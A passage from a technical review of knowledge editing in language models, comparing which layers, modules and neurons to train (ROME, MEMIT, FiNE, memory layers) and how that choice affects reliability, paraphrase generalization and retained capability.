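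Tracing has been a better guide to which token to edit than to which layer. It points to the last token of the subject, which is where ROME works best. Park and Jo tried MEMIT edits at different tokens in two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. The edits worked best at the last subject token, still worked well at the first, and did much worse after the subject. The autoregressive models paired with them, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, showed the same trend. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing was useful here, but no one has checked fact by fact whether the tracing effect predicts the best token.

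This success is hard to use in fine-tuning, which draws on every token in the prompt, so the editor can't choose a token without changing the training procedure.

Park and Jo ranked groups of layers by average tracing effect and by how reliably MEMIT could edit them, and found that agreement between the two rankings depended on the model. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, where editing kept working well in layers beyond the traced ones. Two other methods, one based on gradients and one that removed MLP outputs, each had a correlation of 0.98 with tracing in Dream, so faulty tracing doesn't explain the mismatch. These correlations are between averages, so the 0.98 in LLaDA doesn't contradict the fact-by-fact result in GPT-J. The LLaDA result suggests that tracing many facts can sometimes find a good band of layers for a model, even if tracing one fact can't find the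 best layer for that fact.

An experiment on the multimodal model Gemma 3 gives weak support to the same conclusion. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared layers chosen by tracing with the last three layers. The traced layers scored higher by about half a point or less on reliability, generalization and locality. On finer-grained tests, they scored four points higher on generalization but 2.4 points lower on locality. The last three layers are an easy baseline to beat, though, and the paper did not compare the traced layers with the best layers from a sweep.

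### One good layer for a whole model

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, asked whether each fact needs to be edited at its own layer. They edited GPT-2 XL, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-3-12B on five datasets with R-ROME, a more stable version of ROME. They tried every layer for each fact and recorded the one with the highest reliability. They compared these layers with the single layer that did best on average over the dataset, which they call a golden layer.

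Training one fixed layer for every fact was nearly as reliable as training the best layer for each fact. On zsRE, reliability with the fixed layer and with the best layer was 99.93% and 100% in GPT-2 XL, 96.67% and 96.91% in Llama 2, and 97.63% and 99.97% in Gemma 3. A statistical test found no difference in five of the fifteen combinations of model and dataset. The largest gaps were on WikiBio, a set of longer biographical statements, where the fixed layer reached 82.56% against 88.97% in GPT-2 XL and 85.38% against 92.96% in Gemma 3.

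Even these gaps overstate how much choosing a layer for each fact could help. The researchers tried every layer on each fact and picked the best one using the same score they then reported, so some of the gains are luck. A real method would have to choose the layer before seeing the result. On most datasets, then, a method that locates each fact separately could add very little to reliability, however accurate it was, which makes the regression result less surprising.

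The good layers also depended more on the model than on the data. A layer chosen on a tenth of a dataset did nearly as well on the rest, and a layer chosen on one dataset lost only 1.8 points of reliability on average when used on another. One exception was Gemma 3, where the layer chosen on CounterFact scored 68.07% on WikiBio, against 85.22% for the layer chosen on WikiBio.

"The best layer" also means different layers for different scores, as the results on zsRE show. Layers are numbered from 0.

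| Model | Number of layers | Best for reliability | Best for paraphrases | Best for specificity | Best for portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 19 | 17 | 47 | 29 |
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 18 | 40 | 11 | 22 |

Many layers score nearly the same, so small differences in this table mean little. But GPT-2 XL's best layer for specificity is its last, where ROME-type edits often fail. An edit that changes nothing has perfect specificity, so that score alone is not enough to choose a layer.

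### A score from two gradients

Trying every layer is slow, so Datta and colleagues proposed a score that needs no editing. For each fact in a small sample, they compute the gradient of the loss on the old answer ("Paris") and on the new one ("Rome"), using only the MLP weights of layer L. The layer's score is the sum of the dot products:

φ_L = Σᵢ ∇_L ℓ(Qᵢ, Kᵢ) · ∇_L ℓ(Qᵢ, Kᵢ′)

Here Qᵢ is the prompt, Kᵢ the old answer, Kᵢ′ the new one, and ∇_L the gradient with respect to layer L's weights. The method drops layers with outlying scores and edits the remaining layer with the highest score. This was roughly 30 to 60 times faster than trying every layer.

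They justify the score by the size of the update. Write g for the old answer's gradient at a layer and g′ for the new answer's. To first order, lowering the new answer's loss by δ takes a weight change of length at least δ/‖g′‖. The dot product φ can't exceed ‖g‖·‖g′‖, so if G is the largest ‖g‖ in any layer, then

smallest update needed ≤ δ·G/φ

A high score therefore guarantees that a small update is enough.

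The first step of the argument shows that the length of the smallest update depends only on g′, so ranking layers by ‖g′‖ should be enough, and including the old answer's gradient only loosens the bound. When the researchers tried this simpler ranking on WikiBio, it did exactly as well as the full score in Llama 2 and Gemma 3, but far worse in GPT-2 XL, with 40.61% reliability against 74.84%. The derivation doesn't explain why the old answer's gradient helped in GPT-2 XL.

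The sign of the score is also odd, because it is hard to reconcile with the researchers' idea that the chosen layer is a good place to unlearn the old answer. When φ is positive, a small gradient step towards "Rome" also lowers the loss on "Paris". The highest-scoring layer is therefore one where the gradients for the two answers point in similar directions, perhaps because both steps make the model more likely to name a city.

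The score did well in practice. The next table compares its results on zsRE, in percentages, with those of tracing and the average of three random layers. All edits used R-ROME.

| Model | Layer chosen by | Reliability | Paraphrase generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Random | 85.39 | 59.16 | 97.01 |
| GPT-2 XL | Tracing | 96.65 | 74.67 | 96.08 |
| GPT-2 XL | Gradient score | 98.51 | 81.51 | 95.43 |
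| Llama-2-7B | Random | 95.76 | 81.15 | 98.85 |
| Llama-2-7B | Tracing | 95.87 | 88.59 | 99.23 |
| Llama-2-7B | Gradient score | 96.25 | 89.88 | 99.27 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Random | 81.97 | 76.92 | 79.88 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Tracing | 85.81 | 70.41 | 94.21 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Gradient score | 95.35 | 87.96 | 77.36 |

The gradient score had the best reliability and paraphrase generalization in all three models. In Gemma 3, it scored 17.6 points higher than tracing on paraphrases but 16.9 points lower on specificity, so the better layer depends on which of the two matters more. Its lead over tracing was usually small in the other models. In GPT-2 XL, its combined score was about 2% higher on average across three editing methods and several datasets.

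Layers chosen by tracing did better on paraphrases than random layers in two of three models. This is consistent with averaged tracing giving some information about which layers of a model are good to train, although an average of three random layers is a rough control.

### What may carry over to fine-tuning

Datta and colleagues tested only ROME, R-ROME and EMMET, a batch version of ROME. None of them trains weights by gradient descent.

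The idea that a model has one or a few good layers to train for most facts probably carries over. In the GPT-J regressions, the choice of layer explained about three quarters of the variation in fine-tuning's reliability, and adding each fact's tracing effect explained almost nothing more. LocFT-BF also stayed reliable on two datasets that weren't used to choose its location.

The best layers for MEMIT may not be the best layers for fine-tuning. For Llama-3-8B, Park and Jo found that MEMIT worked best in layers 1 to 4, close to where tracing places recall in Llama-3.1, while Yang and colleagues chose layer 22 for fine-tuning. For Qwen2.5-7B the choices were close, with layers 7 to 10 for MEMIT and layer 6 for fine-tuning. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different datasets and criteria, and MEMIT edits four layers at once. But a gap of 18 layers in the same model suggests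 that the best layer depends on the editing method as well as on the model. If so, using ROME's or MEMIT's layers for a fine-tuning baseline could make it perform worse than it would with better-chosen layers.

The gradient score's justification suits fine-tuning better than ROME. The smallest update in the derivation is a multiple of the new answer's gradient, as is one step of plain gradient descent. With Adam, or with a cap on each weight as in FT-L, the matching quantity would be the sum of the absolute gradients. In either case, the guarantee covers only the size of the update, and in the experiments by Kaplan and colleagues, how far the weights moved was only a rough guide to how much the model forgot. The score might therefore identify layers where a new fact is easy to learn, but not layers where training preserves the old ones.

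## How layer and module affect reliability, paraphrases and specificity

The layers that suit ROME or MEMIT may not suit gradient training, so the most direct way to find good layers and modules for fine-tuning is to try every combination. Yang and colleagues did this for Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, separately fine-tuning each of their five choices of module in every layer on 1,000 zsRE edits.

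The sweep measured reliability, paraphrase generalization and general capability. To save computing, it tested general capability on only three of the five benchmarks (school arithmetic, exam questions and translation). It didn't measure specificity, so it can't show which layers or modules are likely to cause an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome to also change the model's answer about where the Louvre is.

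### Results of the full sweep

| Score | Best layers | Best parts to train |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Nearly all | Nearly all; the down-projection is the steadiest |
| Paraphrase generalization | Early (about 3 to 8), with a smaller peak at about 20 to 25 | Whole layer, whole MLP |
| General capability | Late, with another peak early | Up-projection or down-projection alone |

Fine-tuning taught the edits almost perfectly for nearly every combination of layer and module. Training a whole layer, all the attention or a whole MLP occasionally gave lower reliability at particular layers, while training the down-projection worked at every layer.

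Paraphrase scores varied much more, and followed a similar pattern in all three models. They were highest in the early layers, dropped in the middle, partly recovered in the later layers and dropped again at the end. Capability also had an early and a late peak, but the late one was higher, so the best layers for paraphrases were not the best for preserving capability.

Small differences between places to edit mean little. If a place scores 75% on 1,000 paraphrases, the random choice of facts alone gives a margin of error of about 2.7 points either way. The overall pattern is more trustworthy because it appears in three models.

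Reliability differed little between locations, so Yang and colleagues had to weigh paraphrase scores against capability. They gave priority to capability, reasoning that more varied training examples can improve paraphrase scores. The next table shows results for the chosen locations after 3,000 zsRE edits, with layers numbered from 0.

| Model | Place trained | Paraphrases | Capability before | Capability after |
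|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Down-projection, layer 22 of 32 | 75.83 | 57.26 | 57.04 |
| Mistral-7B | All of layer 23 of 32 | 49.57 | 44.82 | 42.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Down-projection, layer 6 of 28 | 74.37 | 58.52 | 59.07 |

They generally advise training the down-projection in a later layer, but only their choice for Llama follows this advice. The best place in Mistral was a whole layer, and in Qwen it was an early one. They report that Qwen's later layers also did well, so the advice is still a reasonable default.

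The default was also tested on Qwen1.5-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has many MLPs but sends each token to only a few of them, plus one shared expert MLP that processes every token. Training the shared expert's down-projection in layer 20 on 1,000 QAEdit questions gave 96.30% reliability and 40.70% on paraphrases, while capability fell from 47.10 to 45.56. This shows that the default can work in a different architecture, but not that another layer would have done worse.

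Switching to LlamaFactory raised Mistral's paraphrase score on these edits from 49.57% to 71.43% with the same layer trained, so a layer sweep in one codebase may not rank the layers correctly for another.

### More weights, better paraphrases, more damage

Whole layers and whole MLPs did better on paraphrases than single matrices, and worse on capability. Training every weight in the model takes this trade-off to its limit. After 3,000 CounterFact edits in LlamaFactory, the scores were:

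| Model | Paraphrases, one place | Paraphrases, all weights | Capability, one place | Capability, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 71.53 | 95.07 | 56.58 | 31.53 |
| Mistral-7B | 58.60 | 95.67 | 41.70 | 15.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.80 | 76.23 | 59.27 | 53.53 |

Qwen kept its capability when the team trained all its weights on zsRE, but here it lost 5 points from its original 58.52. How much capability a model loses under unrestricted training therefore depends on the edits as well as the model.

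### Carrying a layer over to a larger model

For Qwen's larger relatives, Yang and colleagues replaced the sweep with two rules, keeping either the same layer number (the default rule) or the same relative depth (the proportional rule). Layer 6 is the 7th of 28 layers, so the proportional rule is:

layer in the larger model = (number of layers × 7/28) − 1

In the 14-billion-weight model, the two rules gave nearly the same results on 1,000 zsRE edits:

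| Rule | Reliability | Paraphrases | Capability (62.56 before editing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same layer number | 99.00 | 78.80 | 61.62 |
| Same relative depth | 99.50 | 77.90 | 61.12 |

Yang and colleagues concluded that the default rule is good enough for a model of this size and that the proportional rule works better at 32 billion weights. But both rules gave reliable edits at every size, even in the largest model, where they pick layers 13 apart. The rules probably work because many layers are good enough, not because either rule finds the right one. Without a sweep of the layers in a larger model, nobody can tell how far either choice is from the best.

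This matters most for paraphrases, where results got worse in the larger models under both rules. The best layers for paraphrases may be different in those models, or a single matrix may be too small a share of such a model. Training the whole MLP at the same layer would help distinguish these explanations.

### Attention against MLP

Editing researchers preferred MLPs long before this sweep. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced MEND, an editor that trains small networks to turn an ordinary fine-tuning gradient into a better weight update. The researchers compared editing the attention matrices with editing the MLP matrices in the last few layers of each model. Their success score averages accuracy on the edited prompt and on its rewordings.

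| Model | Weights | Success, attention | Success, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| T5-XL | 2.8 billion | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| T5-XXL | 11 billion | 0.78 | 0.89 |

Editing attention also damaged the two GPT models more than editing the MLP did. In GPT-J, it raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by 0.122, compared with 0.031 for the MLP.

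Mitchell and colleagues suggested that MLP edits work better either because MLPs hold high-level concepts or simply because they have most of the weights. Their experiment can't separate these explanations, because a GPT-J layer has about 134 million MLP weights and 67 million attention weights, so the MLP edits could change twice as many. In Llama-3-8B the ratio is more than four to one.

A later comparison by Ge, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *Time Sensitive Knowledge Editing through Efficient Finetuning*, used more similar numbers of trainable weights for the different modules. They collected real facts that had changed since the start of 2022, such as who heads a government or captains a team, and trained LoRA updates on 1,388 of these changes in the attention matrices, the MLP matrices or both. In LLaMA-7B, this meant 34 million trainable weights for attention, 46 million for the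 MLPs and 80 million for both.

The paper's names for the scores are misleading. The training data were questions and answers, but the "reliability" test was a sentence to complete, so it already measured whether the fact carried over to another format. The "generalization" test used reworded questions, which were closer to the training data. The last column below shows word overlap with the right answer on facts that don't change over time.

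| Model | Trained | Sentence completion | Reworded questions | Unchanging facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Attention | 43.73 | 45.03 | 46.51 |
| LLaMA-7B | MLP | 98.78 | 96.97 | 55.69 |
| LLaMA-7B | Both | 98.99 | 97.33 | 54.11 |
| Falcon-7B | Attention | 98.91 | 93.65 | 49.61 |
| Falcon-7B | MLP | 98.92 | 96.03 | 51.41 |
| Falcon-7B | Both | 99.06 | 96.97 | 49.41 |
| Mistral-7B | Attention | 99.20 | 96.25 | 54.08 |
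| Mistral-7B | MLP | 99.13 | 97.98 | 57.84 |
| Mistral-7B | Both | 99.13 | 98.05 | 54.21 |

Fine-tuning attention failed badly only in LLaMA-7B. In the other two models, it worked as well as fine-tuning the MLPs for learning the edits and scored about two points lower on reworded questions. The LLaMA failure was probably caused by too little training or a learning rate that didn't suit attention. The same problem may explain why Kaplan and colleagues' attention-only training taught a small Qwen model almost nothing, since attention learned 1,000 edits almost perfectly in nearly every layer of the 2025 sweep.

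In all three models, training only the MLPs preserved unchanging facts best. Also training attention lowered the score on unchanging facts by 1.6 to 3.6 points and raised the score on reworded questions by less than one point. With only attention trained, LLaMA-7B learned fewer than half the edits, yet scored 9 points lower on unchanging facts than with only the MLPs trained.

Yang and colleagues' capability scores are consistent with this, because editing single MLP matrices gave the strongest and steadiest results. All the attention in a Llama-3-8B layer has fewer weights than the down-projection alone, so the number of free weights can't explain the extra damage from editing attention. One plausible reason, which none of these experiments tested, is that attention weights control what information reaches each token in every prompt, so a small change affects many answers.

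### Late layers and questions that need two facts

Ge and colleagues also trained the full MLP matrices in only the last five layers of LLaMA-7B, a total of 676 million weights. On the 1,388 changes, this did nearly as well as LoRA on the edits but scored only 44.45 on unchanging facts, about the same as training the entire model (45.31). Limiting training to late layers therefore did not by itself protect unchanging facts, although the comparison with LoRA does not isolate the effect of depth, because the two methods also differ in rank and number of weights.

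The gap widened on the full dataset of about 15,000 facts, particularly for facts with no old answer to replace. On those facts, late-layer training scored 90.99% on reworded questions and 58.44% on sentence completion, while LoRA on attention and MLPs scored 98.22% and 94.86%. One relation, team membership, caused most of the drop. The model had evidently learned many of the new facts only as answers to one kind of question and could not use them in other sentences.

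Multi-hop questions are a stricter test of whether a new fact carries over, because answering them requires the edited fact and at least one other. For example, after an edit that changes the British prime minister, a model might have to name the spouse of the head of the British government. Ge and colleagues trained three adjacent layers of LLaMA-7B at a time, from bottom to top, and tested it on MQuAKE-T, whose multi-hop questions rest on only 96 distinct edits. Training the middle layers helped most, and LoRA on the MLPs helped more than LoRA on attention.

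They regard the MLP result as support for the idea that MLPs store facts. But they adapted only the query and value matrices in the attention condition and all the weights in the MLP condition, so the conditions again differed in size. Size can't explain the middle-layer result, because every window contained three layers of the same shape. That result conflicts with the 2025 sweep, where paraphrase scores dipped in the middle layers. Either using a fact in reasoning depends on different layers from recognizing a reworded question, or the conflict comes from differences in the models and training. No experiment has tested both abilities across the layers of one model under one training procedure.

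### Layer sweeps from 2026

Park and Jo compared layers using MEMIT, which edits four adjacent layers at once. For their main models, they tried every four-layer window on 500 CounterFact facts and ranked the windows by reliability and paraphrase generalization together. They left out specificity because it tended to be highest in windows where the edits hadn't fully worked.

They also tried five windows, on 100 facts, in three more masked diffusion models. Each cell gives reliability, then paraphrase generalization.

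| Layers edited | LLaDA-1.5 | DiffuLLaMA | DiffuGPT-m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 0.89 / 0.48 | 0.93 / 0.57 | 0.81 / 0.41 |
| 2–5 | 0.95 / 0.57 | 0.96 / 0.67 | 0.81 / 0.46 |
| 4–7 | 0.95 / 0.59 | 0.94 / 0.58 | 0.84 / 0.51 |
| 6–9 | 0.95 / 0.56 | 0.91 / 0.47 | 0.91 / 0.52 |
| 8–11 | 0.94 / 0.53 | 0.86 / 0.42 | 0.89 / 0.39 |

As in the fine-tuning sweep, the choice of layer affected paraphrase scores more than reliability, and early layers did well. With only 100 facts, gaps of a few hundredths are noise. The five windows stop at layer 11, so they couldn't show a second peak in later layers.

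In Llama-3-8B, MEMIT's best window differs from the layer that Yang and colleagues fine-tuned partly because the two studies used different selection criteria. Park and Jo chose the window by performance on paraphrases, while Yang and colleagues chose the layer by capability. On paraphrases alone, fine-tuning also worked best in early layers, at about layers 3 to 8.

Park and Jo didn't sweep layers for fine-tuning. Their constrained fine-tuning of LLaDA scored 0.28 to 0.56 below MEMIT on paraphrases and had a specificity of 0.22. The unedited model's specificity was only 0.18, because it seldom gave the right answer to the neighbouring prompts, so the score had little room to fall if editing did damage.

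*Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (November 2026) includes a single-layer baseline that trained the down-projection in layer 8 and did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on legal questions. Its learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁴, 25 times the rate for the ordinary runs, which fits the point that fewer weights have to move further. But the baseline also kept the other runs' LoRA setup with a rank of 128, which leaves about 2.4 million trainable weights instead of 58.7 million in a matrix the size of Llama-3-8B's down-projection. The shortfall could therefore come from the low rank, the single layer or both, so it is weak evidence against training one full matrix.

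### Why paraphrases and capability favour different places

The simplest explanation for the effect of module size is that larger modules allow a larger total change. With Adam, each weight moves a similar distance, so the length of the total change grows roughly with the square root of the number of weights trained. At the same learning rate and number of steps, training a whole Llama-3-8B layer would move the weights about 1.9 times as far as training only its down-projection. A larger change could make the new answer more robust to rewording but also disturb more of the model's other knowledge. The effect of larger batches on capability and paraphrases is consistent with this. But Yang and colleagues don't report how far the weights moved in each location, so their sweep doesn't test the explanation directly. The explanation also fails for attention, where training does more damage with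 fewer weights.

Depth may matter because it determines how many layers come after the edit. Matrix size can't explain the effect, because the same matrix has the same shape in every layer. An early edit can change what the model adds at "Tower", and later layers then pass the new information on in any sentence that mentions the Eiffel Tower. They would also pass on any disturbance to other prompts, which would explain why capability is better after late edits. An edit near the top has fewer layers after it and acts more directly on the answer. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) makes a related argument, that updates to fixed layers mainly fit the target output and leave the underlying association unchanged. In its tests on BLIP2-OPT, a model that answers questions about images, fine-tuning the language part scored 99.96 on simple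 rewordings and 12.56 on finer-grained generalization.

The evidence for this account is indirect. The early paraphrase peak overlaps with layers 2 to 8, where tracing located fact recall in Llama-3.1-8B, which is the sweep's best support for the storage view. However, the overlap in one model could be a coincidence, and neither the storage view nor the downstream-layers account predicts the second paraphrase peak at layers 20 to 25. A direct test would again need to measure the overlap between prompts at each layer, for reworded prompts as well as unrelated ones.

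Layers may also give different results only because the same learning rate trains some of them harder than others. Adam removes much of the difference in gradient size between layers, but the same weight change can still affect the output more in one layer than in another. The group-balanced paper found a similar problem when comparing loss functions. At the start of training, its new loss produced gradients about 2.6 times as large as the ordinary loss did. When the researchers reduced the learning rate by that factor, the new loss's advantage on the trained facts fell from 0.108 to 0.027. A layer sweep at one learning rate is open to the same problem. Tuning the rate separately for each layer, or comparing layers after weight changes of equal length, would help rule it out.

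### Choosing a layer in practice

For a one-off batch of facts, the choice of layer probably won't determine whether the edits succeed if training covers the whole answer and makes repeated passes over the edits. The down-projection about 70% of the way up the model is a sensible starting point because it is small and stable and preserves capability well in Llama-3-8B, but results on Qwen2.5-7B show that it may not be the best choice.

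If paraphrase scores are low, changing the training data is worth trying before changing the layer. The random prefixes that helped Qwen on CounterFact also raised paraphrase scores from 33.23% to 50.93% in Llama and from 39.53% to 49.70% in Mistral, and changed capability by less than one point. An editor who expects genuine rewordings should train on those instead of random prefixes. The next option is to edit an earlier layer or the whole MLP, though this may reduce capability.

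A small sweep is quick. At the reported 0.27 seconds per edit in Llama, 1,000 edits take under five minutes, so comparing the down-projection and the whole MLP at one early and one late layer takes four runs, or less than 20 minutes. Testing all 160 places would take about 12 hours of training, not counting evaluation. The facts used to choose the place should differ from those used for the final score, because the best of many noisy results usually looks better than it is.

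The sweep should include neighbouring facts as well as broad benchmarks, because training a late layer doesn't guarantee that neighbouring facts are preserved. Meng and colleagues' unbounded fine-tuning of GPT-J destroyed most of the model's specificity on CounterFact, even though it trained a layer about as deep as the ones that Yang and colleagues favour in Llama and Mistral. However, GPT-J is an older model, and the training procedure was different.

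## Do carefully chosen sparse subsets beat other subsets of the same size?

A layer sweep compares matrices with tens of millions of weights each. Some editors train far fewer weights, in a few neurons or memory slots chosen by a score. If a fact is stored in particular weights, a good score should identify them, so nearly everything else can stay frozen. But a subset might also do well only because it is small, or badly for the same reason, as when RoseLoRA's sparse corrections learned almost nothing. A matched-size control tests for this by training a different subset of the same size in the same way.

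Reliability is of little use for comparing subsets of the same size. *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025) added one neuron to each of three language models and fine-tuned only that neuron on 100 cases with answers of about 100 tokens. Accuracy, measured by similarity of meaning, came close to 100 in all three models. If one neuron can learn that much, almost any subset can learn a short answer such as "Rome". Subsets therefore have to be compared on paraphrases and on the facts that should stay the same.

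### Knowledge neurons

A neuron is one entry in an MLP's expanded vector. Llama-3-8B has about 459,000 of them, each with its own column of 4,096 weights in the down-projection. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as adding this fixed column, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the token's vector. Changing the column therefore affects a prompt only in proportion to the neuron's activation on that prompt.

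Dai, Dong and colleagues introduced the idea of knowledge neurons in 2021. They scored neurons with integrated gradients, a method for dividing up the credit for a prediction. Let P(x) be the probability of "Paris" after "The Eiffel Tower is located in" when a neuron's activation is set to x, and let a be its normal activation. The neuron's score is

a · ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα

The integral averages the gradient as the activation rises from zero to a. The gradient at a alone could mislead, because it is near zero for a neuron that has already pushed the probability close to 1. If only this neuron's activation changes, the score equals P(a) − P(0), the probability lost by switching the neuron off. If P(Paris) is 0.80 normally and 0.74 with the neuron off, the score is 0.06.

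The knowledge-neuron editor then changes the selected columns by adding scaled embedding vectors, with no gradient training. *Precise Localization of Memories* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on false facts in GPT-J, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The edited models gave the new answer 17% to 21% of the time, compared with 21% to 27% for the unedited models. This poor result doesn't show that the score picked the wrong neurons, since the fixed update could be the cause.

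### FiNE

Pan and colleagues' own editor, FiNE (Fine-grained Neuron-level Knowledge Editing), uses a simpler score and trains the neurons it selects. For neuron i and a token t of the old answer, the score is

activation of neuron i at the prompt's last token × (U·W)ₜᵢ

W is the down-projection and U is the model's output matrix, so (U·W)ₜᵢ measures how strongly the neuron's column promotes token t. A neuron with activation 3 whose column promotes "Paris" by 0.5 scores 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, while a neuron with activation 0.2 whose column promotes "Paris" by 2 scores 0.2 × 2 = 0.4.

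The edit has three steps:

1. Score every neuron outside the last few layers for each token of the old answer.
2. Keep the highest-scoring neurons for each token, which comes to about 20 per fact.
3. Add a trainable vector to each selected column and train these vectors on the new answer. The loss also penalizes changes to the model's predictions earlier in the prompt and repetition of the new answer.

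This method trains about 97,000 weights in Llama 2, while ROME changes a matrix of 45 million. When the researchers edited the actress Pooja Hegde's citizenship from India to Terengganu, the top neuron in Llama 2 was in layer 26, and its column most strongly promoted "India", "Indian" and "Beng".

FiNE's score for a neuron measures only its direct effect on the output logits and ignores what later layers do with its output. That probably explains why FiNE mostly picks neurons in the upper layers, well above the ones that ROME and MEMIT edit. Freezing the last few layers is therefore essential. On Llama 2, fluency, which falls when a model repeats itself, was about 545 with those layers frozen and 408 when FiNE could pick from every layer. The unedited model scored 583.

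### A control with random neurons

As a control in ordinary language models, Pan and colleagues also kept FiNE's editing procedure but replaced the selected neurons with the same number of random ones. In the table, the aliases column tests whether the model gives the new fact when the subject goes by another name. The relation specificity column checks other facts about the same subject, such as the Eiffel Tower's height. For relations with several right answers, the last column measures whether the model keeps the other right answers.

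| Model | Edit | Reliability | Aliases | Relation specificity | Other right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.2 | 74.1 | 37.4 | 33.1 |
| GPT-J | FiNE | 99.8 | 90.6 | 84.2 | 54.2 |
| GPT-J | FiNE, random neurons | 85.6 | 60.8 | 85.0 | 63.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | ROME | 98.7 | 72.2 | 49.1 | 40.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | FiNE | 99.9 | 89.8 | 92.6 | 65.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | FiNE, random neurons | 98.9 | 73.9 | 89.4 | 72.8 |
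| Llama-3-8B | ROME | 99.4 | 74.6 | 41.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | FiNE | 100.0 | 89.6 | 90.5 | 63.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | FiNE, random neurons | 100.0 | 79.0 | 84.1 | 54.7 |

Editing selected neurons instead of random ones helped the new fact carry over to other names for the subject, by 11 to 30 points. It did much less to protect other facts. The selected neurons beat random ones on both measures of damage only in Llama 3, and random neurons kept more of the other correct answers in the other two models. GPT-J's random edits failed 14% of the time, which makes their specificity look better than it is. Most of FiNE's large lead over ROME in relation specificity remained with random neurons, so that part must come from something else in the method, perhaps the small number of weights or the extra terms in the loss.

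In these measures, fewer than 1% of the prompts that test for damage are about a subject other than the edited one, so an edit that also made the model place other Paris landmarks, such as the Louvre, in Rome could still score well.

The control also isn't matched for activation or depth. A random neuron may have almost no activation at the end of the prompt, and then its column has to change a great deal to have any effect. FiNE's score favours active neurons, so part of its advantage could come from their activity, whether or not they have anything to do with Paris. When FiNE could choose neurons only in layer 5 of Llama 2, its alias score was 73.7, the same as for random neurons. In layer 20 it was 87.3. A fairer control would draw random neurons from the same layers and with similar activations.

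In FiNE, raising the number of neurons per answer token from 1 to 20 generally improved scores for using the new fact but slightly lowered scores for leaving other facts alone, a familiar trade-off. With up to 800 edits in GPT-J, FiNE did worse than with single edits but about as well as MEMIT on several measures.

### What it would mean if neurons have one job

Selecting neurons makes more sense if each neuron does something definite, and recent interpretability work suggests that most do. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B have one main job, and roughly another 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job. In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable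 Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues found that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a larger Qwen model's expert MLPs raised its loss by only 2.9%. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated jobs.

If this is right, neurons are sensible units to score, and researchers can check the selected neurons by interpreting them, as with the "India" neuron. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) support this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, with evidence that neurons are as sparse a basis as features obtained by training a second model.

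A neuron with a single function can still contribute to several facts, though. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written as part of a fellowship at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Their first example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B that adds "John" both when the prompt is about the author of the fourth Gospel and when it is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper. Retraining that neuron's column to name a different evangelist could also change the program's name. Similarly, editing a "Paris" neuron would be a poor way to change the Eiffel Tower's location, since the model probably uses that neuron for the Louvre too.

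Shone and Dunlap also found that a model seldom lost a fact until they had altered many neurons. Most of those neurons represented something related to the fact, so the fact is readable but spread across many neurons. In that case, training 20 neurons would add a new answer that overrides the old one without removing it. inneratom-ai (2026) found in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that, across 23 open models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. As models grow, 20 neurons may therefore cover less of what a model does with a fact.

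### Memory layers

Ordinary neurons are hard to isolate because many are active on every token. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with a model that has one layer built so that each token uses only a tiny part of it.

Their model has 1.3 billion weights and 22 layers. In layer 12, a memory layer replaces the MLP. It holds a million slots, each with a key and a value of 1,024 numbers. For each token, the layer

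1. turns the token's vector into a query,
2. compares the query with the keys and picks the 32 best matches,
3. converts the 32 match scores into weights that add up to 1,
4. adds up the 32 values in proportion to those weights, and
5. scales the result by a gate that depends on the token and projects it back to the size of the token's vector.

Four heads do this in parallel. By the researchers' count, each token uses about 33,000 value weights, compared with 50 million in the MLP that the layer replaced.

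A memory layer works like a down-projection whose expanded vector has a million entries, nearly all of them exactly zero. In an ordinary MLP, an edit for one prompt changes the output for another in proportion to the overlap k·k′ between the two prompts' expanded vectors, which is rarely zero. In a memory layer, two prompts that share no slots have zero overlap, so training the values for one leaves the layer's output for the other unchanged. The method trains only the values and freezes the keys, which keeps the lookup from shifting.

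### Choosing slots by TF-IDF

This sparsity isn't enough by itself. Lin and colleagues found that training every slot that a batch had used still caused heavy forgetting, and suggested that some slots serve general purposes such as syntax. They borrowed a remedy from document search, where TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency) ranks a word highly if it is common in one document but rare elsewhere. Here, the batch of training text is the document and the slots are the words. The score of slot i is

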